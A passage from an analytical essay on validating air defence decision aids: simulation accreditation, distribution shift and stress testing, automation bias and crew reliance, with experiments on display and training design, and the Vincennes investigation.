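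They also calculated how often the method would catch a bad simulation. With 20 simulated runs for each threat, it had a 49 to 79% chance of detecting a difference as large as the natural variation in the results. A simulation that was wrong by that much could pass a fifth to a half of the time. Doing more than about ten simulated runs added little, because there was still only one live event for each threat.

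Thomas and Dickinson acknowledge that the method also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. It presumes that the simulation is accurate unless live firings show otherwise, so the simulation passes more easily when the Navy conducts fewer of them.

The record so far gives reason to want more live firings. DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* says that simulations had failed to reproduce the results of many tests on the unmanned ship. Those tests had also exposed critical problems in the defences of carriers and amphibious ships that nobody would otherwise have found. Many of these problems have since been fixed. DOT&E's *LHA 6* for 2015 reports mixed results from live firings in the USS *America* programme. The Navy completed the simulated phase in January 2018, according to DOT&E's *LHA 6* for 2018, but the detailed results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how well the simulations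 agreed with the live firings.

The live phase has been delayed on the carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*, which deployed in May 2023. Unplanned maintenance in early 2025 prevented the firings needed to validate the carrier's simulation, and DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reported in March 2026 that the Navy had not rescheduled them. The Navy expects to retire the unmanned test ship in fiscal year 2029 and has not chosen a replacement. The three-phase design seems statistically sound to me, but it depends most on the firings that are easiest to postpone.

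### Accreditation and simulated attackers

An accreditation covers one version of a simulation, so it goes out of date. The Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator for the F-35 fighter, supplied the final 42% of the mission trials in that aircraft's operational test. It presented more threats, and more modern ones, than open-air ranges could. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* credits a thorough accreditation process but says the simulation's baseline needs updating as the aircraft gains capabilities.

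Other programmes have lacked accredited models. DOT&E reported every year from fiscal year 2010 to 2016 that this limited its use of simulation data on American missile defence. The Navy does not expect to accredit its new test bed for the latest version of Aegis until fiscal year 2028, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*.

Engineers can check a simulated radar or missile against measurements, but they have no such measurements for an enemy pilot's decisions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. A threat evaluation aid for air defence may therefore do well against simulated attackers that behave unlike real ones.

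In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) designed a procedure for validating simulated fighter pilots whose behaviour came from machine learning. Human pilots fly against two sets of opponents, one with machine-generated behaviour and one with behaviour written by professionals. Experts then watch the recordings and rate nine statements about the opponents on a five-point scale, including one about how often they reacted to the human pilots' positions. The ratings rely on the experts' judgement because four former instructor pilots had tried to define objective signs of good and bad behaviour and could not find satisfactory ones.

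The statistical test assumes that the two sets of opponents differ by at least a chosen margin unless the evidence shows otherwise. Unlike the Navy method, this puts the burden of proof on the new model. The result is the number of statements, out of nine, on which the two sets count as equivalent, rather than a pass or fail.

The choice of margin is a weakness because Toubman calculates it partly from the spread of the ratings, so experts who disagree more produce a wider margin. A margin based on how large a difference would matter to the user would be easier to defend. Even then, equivalence to the professionals' models would not prove that either set behaves like a real enemy. The abstract of *Calculated Moves* treats the validity of newly generated models as still needing attention. The procedure also concerns pilot training, and an opponent good enough for that may not be good enough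 to test a decision aid.

### When conditions change

The 3/n rule assumes that test runs resemble the conditions of use. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Probasco and colleagues give a civilian example from 2020, when models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail because the pandemic changed people's habits. They note that operators can sometimes, but not always, see such a decline.

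In air defence, the change may be a new type of drone. If an aid recognises 99.9% of familiar drones but only 80% of a new type, and the new type makes up 30% of the next attack, overall recognition falls to 94%. New terrain changes which aircraft the radar can detect and what else returns an echo. LPD 17's simulated raids took place in the open Mediterranean and the Strait of Hormuz. This was a sensible pair of easy and difficult locations, but the raids provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a Norwegian fjord in the rain.

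A worn or damaged sensor can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of track formation, a radar that detected an aircraft on 90% of scans produced a firm track at the first attempt 97% of the time under the 3-in-4 rule. If detection falls to 70%, that drops to 78%, even though the software and the aircraft are the same.

Changed tactics and deliberate deception are worse, because the attacker chooses the conditions. If an attacker finds and can reproduce the one scenario in 10,000 that causes an error, the aid may fail in every attack of that kind. For deception, testers learn more from the worst case they can find, and how much effort it took to find it, than from an average error rate.

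Testers can estimate some of these effects in advance by holding out whole sites and drone types, as described earlier, as well as whole seasons. Crews also need to know which conditions the tests covered. An aid could warn them when it meets something outside that range, but the method in the 2026 drone study described earlier did little better than guessing at this, which suggests that crews shouldn't rely on such warnings yet.

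### Searching for hard cases

Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find rare failures. A designed experiment chooses combinations of conditions deliberately. LPD 17's 1,600 runs covered every combination of six factors, but 40 well-chosen runs would be enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as each missile from each direction. This would take one week instead of 40 weeks. The smaller design would give only rough failure rates and could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

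A designed experiment cannot reveal problems with a factor it leaves out. Jones and colleagues used one to study timing in the kill chain, but left cases with several simultaneous engagements to future work, although a crew is most likely to need the aid in those cases.

Adaptive scenario search uses the result of each run to choose the next. Suppose an aid fails only when three conditions, such as speed, height and the timing of a turn, each fall within a particular tenth of their range. If scenarios are chosen at random, one in 1,000 will meet all three conditions, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing the failure. If the crew's spare time shrinks as each condition approaches its dangerous value, an adaptive search can try ten values of each condition in turn and find the failure in about 30 runs. Engineers have used a related method, adaptive stress testing, to find near-collisions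 in simulations of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

A search for scenarios in which the aid fails needs a measure that gets worse before the failure occurs. If the measure doesn't change until two tracks suddenly swap, the search may do no better than random testing. The search is also as likely to find a mistake in the simulation as one in the aid, so testers should try to reproduce each failure with recorded data or real equipment. Because the search looks for failures, 30 failures in 100 of its scenarios doesn't mean the aid will fail 30% of the time in use.

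Stress tests are simpler because they make one known difficulty harder and measure how much performance declines. In the 2025 jamming study described earlier, new interference settings made every classifier less accurate, a weakness that more runs with the original settings would not have exposed. Live exercises still find faults. DOT&E's report on Aegis describes how tracking exercises on the cruiser USS *Chosin* in March 2025 revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network through which ships share radar data.

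### Too little military data

Developers need recordings of military flights to train a machine-learning aid, and testers need different recordings to evaluate it. Few are available because real attacks are rare and many recordings are secret, so developers often use civilian flights or synthetic data, despite the weaknesses described earlier.

Collecting military data in dedicated trials takes a large effort. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a trial, announced in May 2025, that involved around 200 scientists as well as military and industry staff. Over five days at Portland Harbour, they recorded radar and infrared data from crewed and uncrewed ships, ground vehicles and aircraft to develop and validate software that detects and recognises targets.

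Such data are valuable because several sensors watched the same scene, but five days in one harbour cover a narrow range of weather and only one stretch of coast. There may be a huge number of recorded images, but they come from far fewer independent flights. Even if the trial had included 100 independent flights and an aid had made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 3%.

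Developers, simulation builders and testers also compete for the same recordings. Ortiz's team fed the results of its validation firings back into the LPD 17 test bed before accreditation. This is a reasonable way to improve a simulation, but a firing used to adjust the model is no longer an independent check on it. A test authority therefore needs to withhold some live firings and recordings from both the aid's developers and the simulation's builders, even when both groups already have too little data.

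## How operators come to depend on the aid, and what reduces it

Most of the tests described so far measure the aid on its own. In use, a crew accepts some of its advice and overrides the rest, so the error rate that matters is the combined rate of crew and aid, which can be higher than the aid's own even if the crew is well trained.

### A model of team error

Suppose the aid answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a track is hostile. Let e be the aid's error rate, a the chance that the crew accepts wrong advice, and o the chance that it overrides right advice. Then

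team error = e × a + (1 − e) × o.

| Aid's error rate (e) | Wrong advice accepted (a) | Right advice overridden (o) | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

A crew that accepts 80% of wrong advice and overrides 1% of right advice is wrong more often than the aid alone. Telling this crew to be more sceptical could easily make things worse. Right advice is 49 times as common as wrong advice in this example, so overriding one percentage point more of the right advice cancels the benefit of accepting 49 points less of the wrong advice. If the crew accepted 50% of wrong advice but overrode 2% of right advice, the team error would rise from 2.6% to 3.0%. To do better than the aid, a crew has to be good at telling which advice is wrong.

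The balance changes if one error does more harm than the other. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as overriding right advice, a one-point rise in o cancels only about a 5-point fall in a.

Better software can also help less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose an upgrade cuts e from 10% to 2%, and the crew is so impressed that it starts accepting 80% of wrong advice instead of 30%. The share of decisions in which the crew accepts wrong advice falls from 3% to 1.6%. The upgrade is still worth having, but it reduces these errors by slightly less than half, while the aid's own error rate falls by four-fifths.

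A single error rate for the team can be misleading when hostile tracks are rare, because a crew that ignored every alarm would have a very low error rate and still miss every attacker. Testers therefore need to measure a and o separately for hostile and harmless tracks.

A high value of *a* doesn't prove dependence either, because the crew might have made the same mistake unaided. If a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken, the aid and the crew both lack the IFF reply. Suppose crews misidentify half of such tracks without the aid, and 80% when the aid misidentifies them too. The aid then accounts for 30 of the 80 percentage points, and better radio procedures might do more about the other 50 than any change to the display.

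### Why crews stop checking

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission by labelling an airliner hostile because the aid did, despite a matching flight plan on the next screen. Overlooking an incoming missile because the aid gave no alarm is an error of omission.

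Experience does not prevent operators from depending on an aid. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments read normal. Nearly all the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which is a reason not to rely on operators' own accounts of why they accepted advice.

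Crews start to monitor the aid less before it has given them any wrong advice to accept. If a check takes 10 seconds and the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a crew that checks everything spends 500 seconds for each mistake it finds. If the aid is wrong 0.1% of the time, the crew spends nearly three hours. Crews with other work will reasonably check less, but they can't know in advance which checks would find a mistake.

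The effect is large in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to watch an automated system while doing two other tasks. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system had varying reliability caught about four fifths. People monitored the system well when that was their only task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a medical review by Lyell and Coiera that similarly concluded that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

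Operators can also keep trusting an aid after its performance drops. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated car trusted other, possibly less capable ones just as much. An air defence crew could likewise carry over its trust after a software update, or when a worn radar starts giving the aid worse tracks.

Loss of awareness is a different problem because it affects crews even when they know the aid has failed. An operator who watches software build the air picture may miss what they would have learned by building it track by track, such as which airliner is late or which aircraft turned ten minutes ago. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed. Those who understood the situation less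 well took longer to decide after the failure, and passive use of the system seemed to explain much of the loss of awareness. An operator who needed 15 seconds to rebuild the picture would use about 40% of the frigate's 37 seconds.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) argues that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is especially problematic when society still holds that person responsible for the result. A captain is in this position if the operations room crew can no longer explain where a hostile label came from.

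Operators take months or years to lose the skills they need to work without the aid, so an afternoon's experiment can't detect the loss. In air defence these skills are mostly mental, and the best evidence about such skills comes from other fields. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display.

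Evidence from medicine also suggests that using an aid may weaken unaided skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The fall appeared within months, though differences between the patients could explain some of it, since they were not randomly assigned to the two periods. A military can measure such a loss in its own crews only if it records how well they work unaided before the aid arrives.

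Under time pressure, a crew may intend to check the advice but run out of time. The outcome then depends on whether the system needs approval to fire or fires unless the crew objects. For example, a crew might fail to respond in time in a fifth of cases and, when it does respond, accept 30% of wrong advice to fire and override 0.5% of right advice.

| If the crew does not respond | Wrong advice to fire that takes effect | Right advice to fire that does not |
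|---|---|---|
| The system fires | 44% | 0.4% |
| The system holds fire | 24% | 20.4% |

The crew's judgement is the same in both rows. A crew that responds too slowly will look dependent on the aid in the results if it meant to veto, and distrustful if it meant to approve. Testers should therefore record failures to respond separately from decisions.

### Ignoring good advice

Crews can also trust an aid too little, often because of false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 tracks, the aid was right 98% of the time, but only 20% of its alarms were real. If the crew responds by ignoring half of the alarms roughly at random, it also ignores about half of the 49 attackers the aid found.

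False alarms and misses affect behaviour differently. After many false alarms, operators respond less often or more slowly to the next alarm. After the aid has missed threats, they spend more time checking the screen when it is silent, which leaves less time for other work. Some experiments have found that false alarms have both effects, probably because they reduce trust in the aid as a whole.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was, on average, worse than no aid. That figure would be a poor pass mark for air defence, because the 98% aid easily exceeds it on overall accuracy even though far fewer than 70% of its alarms are real.

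Missed events may do more harm than false alarms in some jobs. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers looking for aircraft on conflicting courses. With reliable automation, the controllers found conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, although the difference was marginal. One possible reason is that a false alarm, unlike a miss, gives the controller a particular pair of aircraft to check.

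The controllers also felt more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. A reliable aid can therefore reduce operators' confidence in working without it, which may make it harder for a crew to override the aid on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft and targets

In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some received the aircraft's status (what it was), some a recommendation (what to do), and some both. All three kinds of help improved performance when they were right, but when they were wrong, people who had received a recommendation did worse than people who had received only the status. Status is still the software's conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if operators saw the underlying IFF replies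 and flight plans.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure. Software helped them by either organising the relevant information or recommending pairings in one of three ways, and it was right 80% or 60% of the time. Participants decided faster with correct advice than when they worked by hand. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended pairings than if it organised information. When it was right 60% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help.

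Both experiments suggest that giving operators a recommendation is riskier than giving them information when the software is usually right but sometimes wrong, as most air defence aids are expected to be. They don't show that information is harmless, since an operator has little chance of noticing if the software leaves the most dangerous track out of its summary.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a problem very like IFF. Their 24 participants played infantry soldiers with a rifle-mounted device that sent a laser signal to a target. Friendly soldiers carried a transponder that replied. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

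To tell proper use from overuse, the researchers used a method from signal detection theory. *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's (2009) summary of the Canadian defence project that included the study, describes the method. Researchers use the share of enemies and the share of friends that a participant shoots to calculate sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well the participant tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how much evidence the participant requires before firing. The best response bias depends on how many targets of each kind there are and how serious each kind of mistake is, much like the threshold in Ralston's identification software.

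Suppose that firing on a friend and failing to fire on a hostile target are equally bad. If 80% of targets that do not reply are hostile, a participant should hold fire only when other evidence favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If 60% are hostile, evidence of more than 1.5 to 1 should be enough. A participant who still requires 4 to 1 when 60% are hostile is relying on the device too much, and the excess can be measured.

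Participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability themselves. Those who knew the true figure adjusted their standard more appropriately when the reliability changed. Participants' trust in the device was related to both their beliefs about its reliability and their use of it, but those beliefs were not closely related to use. A crew member who can state the correct error rate in an exam may therefore still use the aid badly, so testers have to observe how crews use it.

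Bryant describes a follow-up experiment in which changing how the device was activated and how it displayed its answer altered participants' trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. Anyone using a trust questionnaire to measure reliance could have wrongly concluded that reliance had changed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Each participant did this ten times, sometimes without advice.

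People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI but not its limits. The measure does not quite show this, because it combines switches to correct advice with switches to incorrect advice. Their statistical models also explain only about 1% of the variation in switching, so AI background would be a poor basis for choosing operators.

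Following the advice was also often reasonable. In five untimed practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right later changed their answer after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence of deference under time pressure, because those rounds could also completely hide one of the aircraft's identifying features.

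Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimated from their model that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI.

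These percentages are lower than *a* in the team model because they leave out people whose first answer was already the same mistake as the AI's. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, about 31% of the cadets' final answers were wrong when the AI was wrong (23% from the start and 8% after switching), compared with about 66% of the public's. On this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage came more from recognising aircraft than from resisting bad advice, which supports training crews in identification itself.

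The paper also reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in 44% of cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are almost certainly too high. The analysis is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are roughly the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% = 519). Most of the supposed rejections therefore probably came from people who were right at first and had no reason to change their answer.

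Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when they read that an aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues therefore consider the cadets well calibrated. But the advice in the experiment was right about half the time under both descriptions, so paying attention to the description could not improve anyone's accuracy. In the field, a statement about testing should be informative. But if trained officers respond to such statements as the cadets did, a weak test with an impressive description could make them more dependent on a poor aid.

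### How far students and online samples stand in for crews

Tests on students and online volunteers probably give a good indication of which of two displays is safer. Recommendations, reliable automation and busy conditions make people check less, for reasons that apply to anyone with limited time. Automation errors also affected professionals, including Mosier's airline pilots and Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers.

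The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Even the cadets, who had some military training but no experience in an air defence crew, switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the cadets were also more often men (72%, against 43% of the public sample) and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from military training.

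Laboratory aids are also wrong much more often than a useful air defence aid would be. Researchers would need about 1,500 trials to see how people respond to 30 errors from an aid with a 2% error rate. At ten seconds each, those trials would take more than four hours without a break, so researchers make the aid wrong in 20%, 40% or 50% of trials instead. People check an aid less when it is consistently accurate, so these experiments may underestimate how often a crew would accept a rare mistake.

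On the other hand, most participants work alone with no real stakes, while an operations room has several people who could object. Their presence may help less than it seems to, since later research by Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots. A second opinion adds little if everyone in the room is looking at the same label on the same screen.

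Work with more realistic equipment is under way. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied the accuracy of recommendations about enemy tracks in an F-16 simulator where participants also had uncrewed aircraft to control. This makes it possible to measure a and o for people who are also flying an aircraft.

### Showing evidence or a recommendation

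Results from Crocoll and Coury and from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman favour showing information without a recommendation. For identification, this could mean a display with the IFF history, flight plan, route and radar emissions but no "hostile" label.

The disadvantage is that reading the evidence takes time. If an operator needed two seconds to read each of the six main cues that US Navy personnel used, a track would take 12 seconds, about a third of the frigate's 37 seconds. If several missiles arrived together, the crew could not do this for each one. Evidence alone is also of little use in weapon assignment, where nobody can compare 3.6 million plans. For that task, the aid could show the expected loss from its recommended plan and from the next best one, along with the threat values it used, so that the crew could notice if an airliner had been given a high threat value.

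A reasonable compromise is to use the evidence display for distant and slow tracks and switch to recommendations only when time is short. An airliner detected at 400 km leaves crews plenty of time to spend 12 seconds reading the evidence. The switch needs to be obvious, and crews need to practise it, because they will check the software least when its task is hardest.

### Displaying uncertainty

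Telling operators how reliable an aid is takes no time during an engagement, and it improved participants' use of the combat identification device. Bryant describes a third experiment in that project, which put the reliability information on the display. A symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies. Combining identity and reliability in one symbol led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately.

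*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found a similar benefit among 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator through icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where the ice was. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse an action they had taken on wrong advice.

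Confidence figures have helped less in other laboratory tasks. When the figure was low, people decided more slowly and rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, so accuracy did not improve overall.

A numerical example shows why the results differ. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong, and a crew that sees no confidence marks accepts 16 of the 20. Now suppose the aid marks 100 pieces as doubtful. The crew checks those carefully and accepts only 20% of the wrong ones among them, but it checks the rest less carefully and accepts 95% of the wrong ones there.

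| Wrong advice that carries a mark | Wrong advice that the crew accepts |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 10 |
| 5 of 20 | 15 |

The crew accepts six fewer of the aid's mistakes if the marks cover most of them, but marks that cover only a quarter hardly help. Even with good marks, 88 of the marked pieces of advice are right, and the crew would lose the whole gain by overriding six more pieces of right advice than before. An uncertainty display therefore can't be better than its calibration, which changes when an attack alters the proportion of hostile tracks.

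At 10 seconds per check, checking the 100 marked pieces of advice takes 17 minutes, while checking all 1,000 would take nearly three hours. This saving is a good reason to develop such displays, as long as testers measure what crews do with the unmarked advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which examined warnings of traffic conflicts for people busy with a second task, describes alerts that state a likelihood as promising but in need of more research.

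### Explanations

An explanation shows the operator why the aid reached its answer. For example, Liebhaber and Feher proposed a naval threat display with bars showing how much each cue raised or lowered the rating. The bars could help an operator notice that a "high" rating rests almost entirely on a missing IFF reply.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, right or wrong, and did not improve results beyond what a confidence figure achieved. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that found a similar danger in explanations that are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI.

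Information that helps people check the advice has had better results. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found benefits from greater transparency, which let participants see more of the basis for the advice. It also tested feedback intended to match participants' trust to the aid's accuracy, but the feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefit of transparency.

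Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the operator can compare it with something else. "Hostile because it is flying fast and low" only repeats the rule. "No IFF reply in three attempts; flight plan matches a flight that is 20 minutes late" gives the operator two facts to check. Reading the second explanation might take three or four seconds, but checking the facts could take much longer. A test should therefore include cases in which the explanation is plausible but the advice is wrong, and should time the whole decision, including the checks.

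### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If operators record their own answer before seeing the aid's, the aid can't influence their answer, and any disagreement becomes visible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice about food. Among 199 participants, these procedures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, so a busy crew might enter any answer just to get past the question.

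Every participant in the large aircraft identification surveys answered before seeing the advice, so the surveys can't show whether this procedure works. They do show that it isn't sufficient, since some people still gave up a correct answer. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants seven or ten seconds for their first answer. On the frigate, that would take 19% to 27% of the 37 seconds available for each track, before the crew looked at the aid's answer.

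The first answer is also less independent than it looks if the aid and the crew start from the same assumptions. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which soldiers were hostile. When instructed to expect a threat, they wrongly identified somewhat more friends and neutrals as hostile, although the effect was marginal. An intelligence warning could influence both an operator and an aid that uses it as evidence, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seemed.

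The procedure makes most sense for tracks that the crew has minutes to identify and for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as changing a track from unknown to hostile. After the watch, testers can also use the recorded first answers to measure how often operators would have been wrong without the aid. They need this measure to separate dependence from ordinary mistakes.

### Practice with failures

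Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated life-support plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had met wrong diagnoses in training, while others had only been told that they could happen. Those who had met them later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything they should have, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

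Practice with failures of the aid adds no time to an engagement except for the extra checking it is meant to encourage. Too many failures in training, however, can teach crews to distrust an aid that is usually right. Instructors can limit this by using realistic causes, such as two tracks that swap identities at a crossing, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder or a misaligned radar. Crews then learn when to check and can accept most of the advice without checking. Instructors should score how often crews override correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice, because a one-point rise in overrides of correct advice can cancel most of the benefit.

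General reminders to stay alert are cheaper but probably much less effective. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls, but required no training with the update, and the regulator opened a new investigation four months later. An update that changes how an air defence aid fails is a good time for crews to practise with the new failures, because they will otherwise look for the old ones.

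Operators' dependence on the aid is shaped by procedures as well as individual training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the US Army's use of Patriot, which favoured the software, with the US Navy's use of Aegis, which favoured the crew. Operators whose standing orders are to follow the aid unless there is a clear reason not to may follow wrong advice even without automation bias, and changing the display will not prevent this.

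### Regular work without the aid

Doing the job by hand should protect both awareness and skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had some participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, these participants noticed its failures more often than people who had never taken over. The study did not test how long the benefit lasts over weeks of routine watches. Casner's findings on pilots suggest that the manual work should include thinking tasks, such as identifying tracks and ranking threats, because those skills fade more than the ability to operate the console.

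Switching the aid off during a real watch would remove its protection, so it would be safer to hide its advice from one operator while a colleague continues to use it, or to practise on recorded traffic. An hour a week at one track a minute would give each operator about 3,000 unaided identifications a year. Most of the tracks would be airliners, which are easy to identify, so instructors would need to add difficult cases. Comparing the operators' answers with the aid's would show which operators were losing the ability to work alone, and on which kinds of track.

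## What investigations of mistaken and missed engagements found

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice, but their participants do not fire real missiles. Investigations of real engagements can show how a sensor fault, a wrong label and a crew's expectations combined in one control room. They are weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because militaries rarely investigate a crew that had the same problems but held fire. Most of the systems in these cases used rules written by engineers, not models trained on data.

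### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner's track second by second. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the recordings with what the crew remembered.

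| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude an operator later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 41 km | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 28 km | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 19 km (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The recalled altitudes come from three operators. The airliner climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It passed through 7,800 feet again only as it fell, 33 seconds after the hit, so some operators may have remembered an altitude they saw after the launch.

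The crew also believed, largely because of one IFF reply, that the aircraft was an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. To question an aircraft, the identification operator had to place a window around it on a separate IFF console, and the window did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He left the window over the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Unusual atmospheric conditions would have helped the signal reach the ship. The console displayed a real reply, but the operator attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The main Aegis computers matched only a civilian-type code to the airliner.

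Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude in real time. A petty officer reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. The air warfare officer passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

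Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new data to what they already expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out only distances, which really were falling, and that listeners might have mistaken them for altitudes.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused 4474 for a US Navy jet that was descending far away, so a query for 4474 returned the jet's data. An airport's history page is a weak source, but Fogarty's timeline partly fits this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 200 km away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed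 as 445 knots, when it had been about 380. However, the timeline puts the other aircraft at 11,900 feet and does not mention a descent.

The shootdown is a poor example of automation bias, since Fogarty concluded that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis's data alone. Fogarty also concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", but the design made its data hard to use. The large display drew the airliner's corridor, 20 nautical miles wide, as a single line slightly off its true centre. Rogers treated the aircraft's position, about three miles from the centreline, as suspicious. Aegis may have passed verification, but its displays were poorly validated for a crowded sky close to an airport.

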